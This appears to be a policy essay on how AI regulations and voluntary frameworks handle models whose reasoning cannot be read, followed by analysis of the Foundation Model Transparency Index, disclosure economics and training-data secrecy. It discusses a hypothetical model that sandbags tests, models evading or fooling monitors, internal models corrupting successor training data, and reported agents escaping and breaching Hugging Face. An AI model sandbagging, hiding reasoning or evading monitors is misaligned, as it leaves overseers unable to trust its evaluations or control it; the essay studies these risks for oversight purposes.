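The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer assesses a model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and documents the decision in a model report. Developers following the code also report on monitorability, and according to Constantin, they report to the EU's AI Office. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the code's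 deadlines for reporting serious incidents as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Heron's developer would therefore have to explain to a regulator why the model's risks were acceptable. That is more than OpenAI's voluntary framework guarantees, although the regulator would still rely on evidence the developer had gathered. The duty also continues after release. OpenAI commits to updating a model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. A discovery that Heron had been sandbagging would presumably meet that condition.

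California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, imposes its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework. According to Charnock and colleagues, the framework must cover how the developer reduces catastrophic risks, how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it handles a model that circumvents oversight. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

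SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of what it promises. If a framework doesn't mention unreadable reasoning, the developer of Heron can follow it fully and never examine the issue. The deadlines for reporting incidents don't apply either, because Heron has had no incident. Charnock and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use and requires developers to provide confidential quarterly summaries of the risks.

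| Framework or law | Provision that comes closest to Heron | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Advisory group reviews the test scores and can ask for deeper tests | None required, some delay possible |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Exploratory loss-of-control tiers, and caution where OpenAI can't rule out a threshold | Could stop the release, at OpenAI's discretion |
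| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Model report justifying the risks, with monitorability included | Report to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework that the developer must follow | Report, with other effects depending on the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Framework covering circumvention of oversight, with confidential summaries | Report |

Unreadable reasoning would not automatically stop Heron under any of these provisions. That doesn't prove the rules are badly designed, because the capability thresholds keep harmless systems out of an expensive process. An email spam filter may also be a neural network that nobody can interpret, and it would be silly to require special permission for it, so any rule about opacity would need something similar. The problem with Heron is that it does work a highly capable model might do, and the evidence that it is below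 the thresholds comes from tests that its opacity makes less trustworthy.

A reasonable compromise would be to require a larger safety margin for less readable models. If a developer could normally accept a score of 80 on a test with a threshold of 100, it might require a model like Heron to score below 50, or require a separate demonstration that the model was trying its best. OpenAI's plan to assume a conservative upper bound for a sandbagging model already works roughly this way, and the company could apply it whenever it can't rule out sandbagging.

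### Whether safeguards already cover opacity

Defenders of the current frameworks can reply that the frameworks don't need a separate rule about opacity, because their safeguards depend on monitoring. A developer of a dangerous model has to show that its safeguards work. If one safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and that reasoning is unreadable, the developer can't show that the monitor works. It then shouldn't release the model until it has made the model easier to monitor or found a different safeguard.

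OpenAI's recent plans give this reply some support. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research, then tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour when staff use them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new token-by-token monitoring is mandatory for the company's most capable training runs. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so OpenAI is willing to use some extra computing power for oversight.

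Mandatory monitoring might well cover Heron even though it is below every danger threshold. But unless the rules also required a monitor that can interpret the model, Heron's developer could run one on every token, accept the 20% overhead, and learn very little.

The reply also assumes that a developer needs monitoring to make its case. The OpenAI framework gives five examples of arguments that a model won't cause severe harm through misalignment: it can't act autonomously, it consistently applies human values, it reliably follows instructions, people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or it lacks the access it would need to do damage. A developer can probably build a case without relying on oversight. That would be reasonable for some models. If a model has no internet access and can only suggest edits to a document, its developer may be able to show that it is safe without understanding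 its reasoning.

The argument from human values is much weaker for an unreadable model, because the developer would have to infer the model's values from its behaviour, and the model might behave differently when it recognises a test. The framework does not make clear how weak an argument can be before OpenAI rejects it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch finds version 2 clearly better than the previous version but criticises its sections on safeguards for generally setting no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

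A developer could make the reasoning explicit in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend safety cases as an improvement on relying on benchmark scores, partly because they can combine test results with audits and incident history and state which risks remain. A good safety case for Heron would have to state that nobody can read Heron's reasoning and explain why the rest of the evidence is enough. Reviewers could then see which conclusions depended on trusting the scores, though Heron's reasoning would still be unreadable.

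The indirect protection is therefore reasonably strong for a model that has crossed a threshold, if the developer applies it strictly, but the developer may never have to make the argument for a model below the thresholds.

### Models used inside the company

Heron's developer might keep it in-house instead of releasing it as a product, and use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. Customers and outside researchers would then be unable to notice strange behaviour, and the developer might not announce that the model existed.

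Charnock and colleagues propose what developers should disclose about internal deployment. They focus on "privileged tasks", which include AI research, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems used to build them. Unlike some earlier definitions of internal deployment, theirs includes models that the public can also use. Otherwise, a developer that put a model in charge of the company's safety tests could avoid disclosing this by also selling access to the model.

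Charnock and colleagues worry mainly that a misaligned or compromised model could do lasting damage from such a position. It might distort safety research, hide vulnerabilities in code, or corrupt its successor's training data. If Heron corrupted that data, the fault could appear years later in a seemingly unrelated model. They also think disclosure would help outsiders follow how quickly AI is automating AI research and push developers to improve their practices.

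Existing rules cover internal use of models inconsistently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers an agent used only internally if it is a substantial advance in capability, and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High cyber threshold. OpenAI's governance framework covers externally released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. California law requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU code requires a model report to describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But according to Charnock and colleagues, neither the California law nor the EU code specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose or make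 public.

They suggest questions in four areas: the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, the safeguards, and internal governance. The full list asks for monitorability scores and whether the developer has tried to get the model to fool its monitors, which would be especially informative about Heron. Because answering everything would be a burden, they give priority to four questions:

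- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Developers would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. With a fixed schedule, a company can't avoid reporting by deciding that nothing important has changed. Reports tied only to product launches would miss models that are never released.

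Developers' objections are mostly reasonable. Details about how a company uses its models could reveal its research strategy, and a description of its monitors could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade them. News that one company had moved a lot of computing power to automated research might make its competitors rush to do the same. Companies also risk embarrassment, and a company that has to publish whatever it finds may avoid examining its own practices too closely.

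Charnock and colleagues would deal with most of this by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors. That seems a good solution for trade secrets and security. It works less well for embarrassment, as they partly acknowledge, because a regulator who reads the confidential version may still object to what it finds. They argue that the company benefits from finding problems early. That is true of problems that would otherwise hurt the company, but less obviously true of those that mainly harm other people.

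Verification is harder, because an outsider with no access to an internal model would have little chance of noticing if its developer understated the risks. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because written reports create a record that regulators can use later. This seems optimistic, since a record deters lying only if someone eventually learns the truth.

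Direct access gives outside evaluators better evidence. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later examined the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The summer's break-in also shows why outsiders might want to check that a safeguard is running. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had never been monitoring the model that escaped.

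### Making opacity itself reportable

A more direct solution is to have developers report how readable their models are. Davies and Bearman propose this in the same work that reviewed Astra's monitorability. They treat chain-of-thought monitoring as a chain of five conditions, all of which have to hold, and suggest an indicator for each:

- Access: whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the model's architecture.
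- Naturalness: how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy).
- Faithfulness: whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer.
- Detection: what proportion of harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system.
- Uplift: how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

Faithfulness needs several tests because a chain of thought can mislead in different ways. To find out whether a model is making up reasons afterwards, researchers can plant a hint that changes its answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They can also alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relied on the text. Finally, they can reword the text without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

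Heron would do badly on these indicators at release, before any incident. Its naturalness score would be 0, its uplift would be about nil, and qualified outsiders would find no text to read. The indicators would also be useful for less extreme models, since a score that fell from 3.6 to 2.9 over several releases would show a trend that no single system card could. Uplift needs more careful interpretation, because it can fall when the reasoning becomes less informative, but also when monitors get better at judging actions, which would be good news.

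Davies and Bearman chose the five from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a good measurement existed, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could produce it, and how realistic it was to expect developers to adopt it. The last two criteria make the proposal practical, but they also favour information that companies are already comfortable sharing. They left out most data about the causes of poor monitorability, such as training that pressures a model to hide its reasoning, because it is commercially sensitive and hard to verify. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the scoring was fairly subjective. One author assigned the scores, another reviewed them, and about ten researchers commented.

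Davies and Bearman then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. None of the three reports all five indicators, although each indicator has been reported by at least one of them. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible. This is probably right, but the detailed results are less encouraging than the summary. All three developers received full marks for uplift, but their disclosure on the other four indicators was partial. This can mean that a developer used only one method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or released summaries instead of the underlying data. Even the uplift figures are hard to compare, because the companies use different tasks and measurements.

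Nearly all the numbers also come from the developers' own tests. Outsiders still have limited access, and only with the company's agreement. Google DeepMind has said it may let evaluators see raw reasoning if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture with outside evaluators when those details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that they could easily leak. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with much deeper access, through either evaluators who work inside the companies or an independent verification organisation.

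The Astra case suggests that reporting would not by itself prevent a decline in monitorability, but Davies and Bearman think it could help with a coordination problem. A developer may be reluctant to keep its models' reasoning readable if it suspects that its competitors won't, and published scores would let each company check what the others were doing. This might work among a few companies that all value monitorability, but it could backfire if the scores showed that a rival had gained a large advantage by giving it up.

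Two other proposals go further. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research want developers to publish a policy stating which architectures could make a model harder to monitor and what evidence would rule this out. The AI researchers Shah and Dragan would require a developer that moves away from chain-of-thought reasoning to show that the model hasn't become harder to monitor. Under that rule, Heron's developer would have to show that people could still detect the model's misbehaviour, even though Heron has low test scores and a clean record.

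## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the economics of voluntary disclosure

Most proposals for reporting monitorability ask developers to publish information that few now publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best record of what companies disclose when little compels them to. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) A team from several American universities has compiled the Index three times since October 2023. It measures company secrecy and has little to do with model opacity.

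### How the Index works

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. Because all indicators count equally, a company gains as much by disclosing how much water it used in training as by publishing a risk evaluation.

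For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to write reports on their flagship models, answering the indicators one by one. Seven agreed. The team also scored six companies that sent no report but seemed too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. For these, it searched websites, model cards and papers itself with help from an AI agent, and people checked the agent's findings.

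Two researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its provisional scores and could contest them or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. The final scores therefore partly reflect how much work each company was willing to put into the exercise.

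The remaining companies have no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition of the index, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report | Main customers |
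|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company | Businesses |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team | Both |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company | Both |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company | Both |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index team | Both |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company | Consumers |
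| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index team | Both |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team | Both |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index team | Consumers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index team | Both |

Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The 13 companies satisfied an average of only 15% of the indicators on basic properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, and eight satisfied none. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) similarly reports that none of sixteen notable open model releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

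Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Wan and colleagues explain that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer can't easily tell whether a high capability score reflects ability or memorized answers.

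A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it discloses about safety. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 overall but satisfied only four of the ten indicators on the model's risks and the measures taken against them. OpenAI scored 35 overall but satisfied seven of the ten. It disclosed more than Writer about whether it had tested for dangerous behaviour, but less about what it had spent on training.

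### Why the fall since 2024 is hard to interpret

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The method changed both times, so the scores don't by themselves show that companies became more open and then less so.

In 2023, the team scored developers only on information it could find in public. For the next edition, it asked companies to write reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) estimates that information companies published for the first time during this process added 14.2 points to the average developer's score. This was a real gain in transparency, probably prompted by the team's request.

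Only nine of the 2025 indicators were unchanged. The team adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. Several became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier.

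The companies changed as well. Nine appear in both editions, and their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. So the nine returning companies account for only about 6 points of the 17-point drop, and the other 11 come from replacing fairly transparent companies with secretive ones.

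Even those 6 points partly reflect the stricter indicators. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, so they may have lost points for information the team couldn't find. Still, scores fell for seven of the nine companies, some by much more than a typical change in method would easily explain. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs each lost fewer than 10. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16 under the same new indicators.

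There was no sign of a 2026 edition by mid-November 2026. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news article from 13 October, still treats the 2025 edition as current. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises the 2026 AI Index, a separate and broader Stanford publication, which repeats the Transparency Index's measurement of the fall. The Transparency Index therefore can't show whether disclosure improved or worsened during 2026.

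### Information that companies stopped publishing

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from cases where a company once answered a question and later didn't, because a stricter standard can't explain those. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and also its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of these for its newer model.
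- Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type. In 2025 it gave the type and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.
- OpenAI had described how it detects and punishes misuse of GPT-4, with warnings, suspensions and bans. The system card for o3, its flagship model in the 2025 edition, covers enforcement much more thinly.

These comparisons are imperfect because most of them involve different models. Mistral's fall partly reflects its change from a small model that anyone could download to a larger one available only through the company. But OpenAI must know who supplied its computing power, so a change of model doesn't explain why it didn't disclose this.

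Some omissions matter more for safety than others. Outsiders lose little by not knowing the name of a cloud provider, but details of enforcement help them judge whether a ban on, say, writing malware has any effect. Meta published the kinds of request that Llama 2 should refuse, but it published nothing similar for Llama 4, for which it released no technical report.

Wan and colleagues link these reversals to the field's shift from research to a commercial market. The companies' explanations fit that account. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google argued in some cases that disclosure would also help attackers.

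### Priorities or incentives

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more than the others. The four in the Index averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that focus on consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they want to know about its training data and safety tests before they buy. Consumers choosing a chatbot are less likely to ask about these things.

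The four business sellers scored higher even among the seven companies that wrote their own reports, averaging 68 against 36 for Google, Meta and OpenAI. Comparing only these seven matters because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, and all four business sellers did so. With so few companies, the gap is only suggestive, particularly as Amazon, one of the four, scored 39.

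The Index team also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scores fell between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues read this as a sign that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

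This reading is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Of the six companies included in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent when the Index began and are now the least, so the wish to avoid a low rank can't be very strong. DeepSeek, which is not a member, scored 32. Companies with similar totals may also have made different choices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70.

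Wan and colleagues also make the broader claim, repeated by Stanford HAI, that scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency, and only secondarily the pressures on the industry. Their main argument is that companies vary too much for market conditions to make secrecy necessary. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none.

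The argument counts against the idea that every AI company is under the same irresistible pressure, but it is weaker against explanations based on incentives in general, because companies' incentives differ. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions. A company whose methods are worth hundreds of millions gives up more by publishing them. Wan and colleagues themselves observe that developers are most secretive about computing power for the models thought to use the most of it.

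IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 in a year when its business hardly changed, and a management decision is the most natural explanation. Incentives seem to explain fairly well which topics companies avoid and which kinds of company disclose more, while priorities probably explain much of the remaining difference between individual companies.

There is some evidence that scrutiny from the Index leads companies to disclose more. AI21 Labs released its first model card for an existing model while taking part in the 2024 Index. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with prompting some of these disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues also cite a study of an earlier index that ranked technology companies on their privacy and free-expression policies. Based on interviews and internal documents, the study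 concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies.

But companies can avoid much of this scrutiny by not taking part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score. Whether that was sensible depends on what people conclude from its absence. Economists have studied for more than forty years what people infer when a company withholds information.

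### Why silence should be expensive

In theory, a company shouldn't gain by hiding bad news, because its customers should notice that it is hiding something. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this "unravelling" argument in 1981.

Imagine many sellers whose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost, but can't lie about it. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

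If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect average quality and pay 50. A seller with a quality of 90 would then do better by disclosing and charging 90, and every other seller above 50 would also gain by disclosing. Once those sellers have disclosed, buyers know that silent sellers lie between 0 and 50 and pay them only 25, so the sellers between 25 and 50 want to disclose too. The price paid to silent sellers drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and eventually everyone has disclosed except the worst seller, who has nothing to gain. This happens without a law, as long as buyers are sceptical and sellers can honestly prove their quality.

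If AI companies worked this way, a missing risk evaluation would be as damaging as a terrible one, so a developer with decent results would publish them to avoid the suspicion that they were worse. But nine of the 13 companies in the Index didn't publish risk results at release, so at least one of the assumptions behind this prediction must be wrong.

### Three ways for silence to survive

**Disclosure can be costly.** Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a small cost stops the unravelling before it reaches the bottom. Suppose disclosure costs *c*, and sellers above some quality *t* disclose. The silent sellers then range from 0 to *t*, so buyers pay them *t*/2. The seller exactly at *t* must be indifferent between the two choices:

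*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*

If *c* is 10, sellers with a quality above 20 disclose and the lowest fifth stay silent. A seller with a quality of 15 would keep 5 after paying to disclose, but gets 10 by staying silent. If *c* is 40, four fifths of sellers stay silent, including many good ones. If *c* is 50 or more, nobody discloses.

For an AI company, *c* includes staff time, the value of trade secrets to competitors and the risk of lawsuits. As *c* rises, silence becomes weaker evidence that a seller is bad. When *c* is low, a buyer can safely assume that a silent seller is bad, but when *c* is 40, silent sellers average 40, and a buyer who assumed the worst would often be wrong.

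**The seller might not know.** Ronald Dye added this possibility in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, but a quarter of sellers have never measured their quality and can't prove that they haven't. Buyers can't tell them from sellers who are withholding a bad result. In the example, every informed seller whose quality is below 33.3 stays silent. Half of the silent sellers are then concealing a result and the rest have none to report, but buyers pay 33.3 to all of them.

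**Buyers might not be suspicious of silence.** Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a two-player game. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. The theory predicts that a receiver who hears nothing will guess 1.

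Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence. The players also stated what they expected each other to do. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, so those who hid a low number generally did so because they had good reason to think it would work. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, for example, a sender with a 2 does better by saying nothing.

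Receivers trusted silent senders too much when they didn't get repeated feedback about their guesses. This seems important for AI, because customers rarely find out what a silent company knew. A column on the economics site VoxEU discusses the experiment and recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means.

The seller example shows how much buyers' trust can affect disclosure. If buyers always value a silent seller at 50, only sellers with quality above 50 + *c* disclose.

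| Cost of disclosure | Silent sellers if buyers are sceptical | Silent sellers if buyers value silence at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except the very worst | Below 50 |
| 10 | Below 20 | Below 60 |
| 40 | Below 80 | Below 90 |

Trusting buyers also pay too much. If disclosure costs 10, the products of silent sellers are worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average, but trusting buyers pay 50. Sceptical buyers pay the right price on average, however many sellers stay silent. Even then, silence does harm if people would have used the missing information to do something other than set a price, such as refuse to deploy an unsafe model.

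### How well this fits AI developers

All three explanations seem to apply to AI developers, though probably to different parts of what they withhold. High disclosure costs are most plausible as a reason for withholding information about training data and computing power. They are less plausible for safety test results, since a summary would usually give competitors little help, although it could still be useful in a lawsuit.

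The consumer market fits the case of buyers who trust a developer despite its silence. A subscriber learns within an hour whether a chatbot writes well, but may never learn that it gave dangerous medical advice in a test the developer didn't publish. Without that feedback, the subscriber has no particular reason to become more suspicious of silence. Business customers may have lawyers and purchasing departments that ask for documents and notice when they don't arrive, which would help explain why their suppliers disclose more.

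Dye's explanation fits AI unusually well because models are opaque. An AI developer may be telling the truth when it says it doesn't know whether its model would deceive users, whereas a car manufacturer that said it didn't know whether its brakes worked would be lying or negligent. OpenAI, for example, was telling the truth when it admitted that it probably couldn't catch deliberate underperformance by Astra. The harder models are to understand, the more believable it is that a silent company has nothing to report, and the safer it is for a company with bad results to keep quiet. A company might even decide not to run a test, because not knowing a result is easier to defend than hiding it.

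Buyers also can't easily verify that an AI model is safe, whereas every version of the example assumes that sellers can prove their claims. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM published a risk evaluation with the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat it, and only five named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks. If buyers can't distinguish a careful test from a superficial one, a developer with an excellent result gets little reward for publishing it. The unravelling may then never start, because it depends on the best sellers disclosing first.

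Independent testing could partly fix this, since an outside evaluator with a good reputation and enough access could confirm a developer's results. If most developers had their results confirmed, silence from the others would look more suspicious. But the developer usually decides whether to let the evaluator in, so granting access is another voluntary disclosure with its own drawbacks.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

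The example depends on buyers caring about everything a seller might disclose. That is roughly true of a used car's engine but much less true of AI safety, because many of the people a dangerous model could harm never bought it.

A bank choosing a model for its staff has good reason to ask whether the model leaks customers' data or makes mistakes with numbers. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger develop a biological weapon, because almost all the damage would fall on other people and the bank's choice of supplier wouldn't prevent it. The bank might understand that a missing biosecurity test is a bad sign and still buy the model. Similarly, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face whether or not it was an OpenAI customer, and they did.

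Suppose quality in the example means safety, and buyers pay only for the share *s* of it that protects them. A seller that proves a quality of *q* can charge only *s* × *q*, so the cutoff for disclosure becomes 2*c*/*s*. If disclosure costs 10, sellers above 20 disclose when buyers care about all of the safety. The cutoff rises to 40 when buyers care about half of it and to 100 when they care about a fifth. At 100, no seller discloses, even though buyers are fully sceptical and the information may be very valuable to everyone else.

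This problem needs a different remedy than buyers' excessive trust does. Teaching customers to be suspicious would help the chatbot subscriber, because the subscriber is the one who might get bad medical advice. It would do little about the bank, which already understands the situation. Changing the bank's behaviour would require making the harm to outsiders matter to the developer or the buyer, through legal liability, regulation or public pressure.

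If courts made developers pay for harm to outsiders, developers would have a stronger reason to build safe models. But liability could also discourage them from publishing the test results that outsiders most need, because a result showing that a company knew of a danger could become evidence against it. A rule that requires publication avoids this problem better than one that only punishes harm, because a company can't reduce its legal risk by withholding results. It could still reduce that risk by testing less, unless the rule also required the tests.

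Customer demand doesn't explain all of the Index's results. Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied seven of the ten indicators on risks and safeguards, and both publish tests for dangers that would mostly affect people who never use their products. Google, which competes with them for many of the same customers, satisfied three, though it may have lost a point because its report on Gemini 2.5 was late. If buyers were the only audience, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had little reason to publish so much more than Google did.

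## Secrecy about training data and reasoning text

AI developers risk different losses by disclosing different kinds of information, whereas the seller example used one number for everything a company might lose. A list of training data can help copyright holders sue, while the text of a model's reasoning can help competitors build a similar model. From the public's point of view, keeping competitors from building a similar model is a better reason for secrecy than avoiding copyright lawsuits.

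OpenAI was unusually frank about withholding information in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It said it had trained the model on public data, such as internet data, and on licensed data. It gave no further details about the dataset, and none about the model's size, hardware, computing power or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

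Those reasons make sense for the training method, which could help a competitor or a careless developer build something similar, but they are less convincing for the sources of the data. Disclosing that GPT-4 was trained on a particular collection of novels would hardly have made anyone more dangerous, though it might have helped the novelists bring copyright claims. OpenAI didn't cite legal risk as a reason, and it is unclear whether it influenced the decision. Before the end of 2023, several authors and The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement.

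### How a list of sources becomes evidence

An author who sues an AI developer for copying her book needs to show that it did, and model opacity makes this hard for outsiders. A chatbot that can summarise the plot may have been trained on the novel or only on reviews of it, and nobody can find the book by inspecting the model's weights. A detailed list of training sources could quickly show whether the book was used.

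In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, relying partly on public information that it had trained on the Pile, a collection of datasets that included nearly 200,000 pirated books. The lawsuit gave their lawyers access to internal evidence, which showed that Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages could in theory have reached $75 billion.

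Anthropic's main legal problem was where it got the books. A developer that had bought every book would have much less to fear from publishing its sources. But even a developer that believes it acted legally may prefer not to give potential plaintiffs a list of them, because the law is still unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked to appeal a ruling that Meta's training on their work was fair use, arguing that courts had already disagreed about the question.

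That is a sensible position for a company's lawyers, but a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy, since some of those plaintiffs may have valid claims. Secrecy about data also hides information that matters for safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that knowing how a developer obtained its data helps people judge whether the data might contain child sexual abuse material and whether someone could have tampered with it. A brief by AI researchers and two advocacy groups, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), adds that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and "benchmark contamination", where a model's training data includes the questions used to test it.

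### California's disclosure law and xAI's challenge

This brief defends AB 2013, California's training-data transparency act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law covers systems released as far back as 2022. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that developers don't have to publish their models' weights or architecture, or the full contents of the datasets. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state's attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

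xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day, xAI posted a short summary that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more. Its lawsuit claimed that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow.

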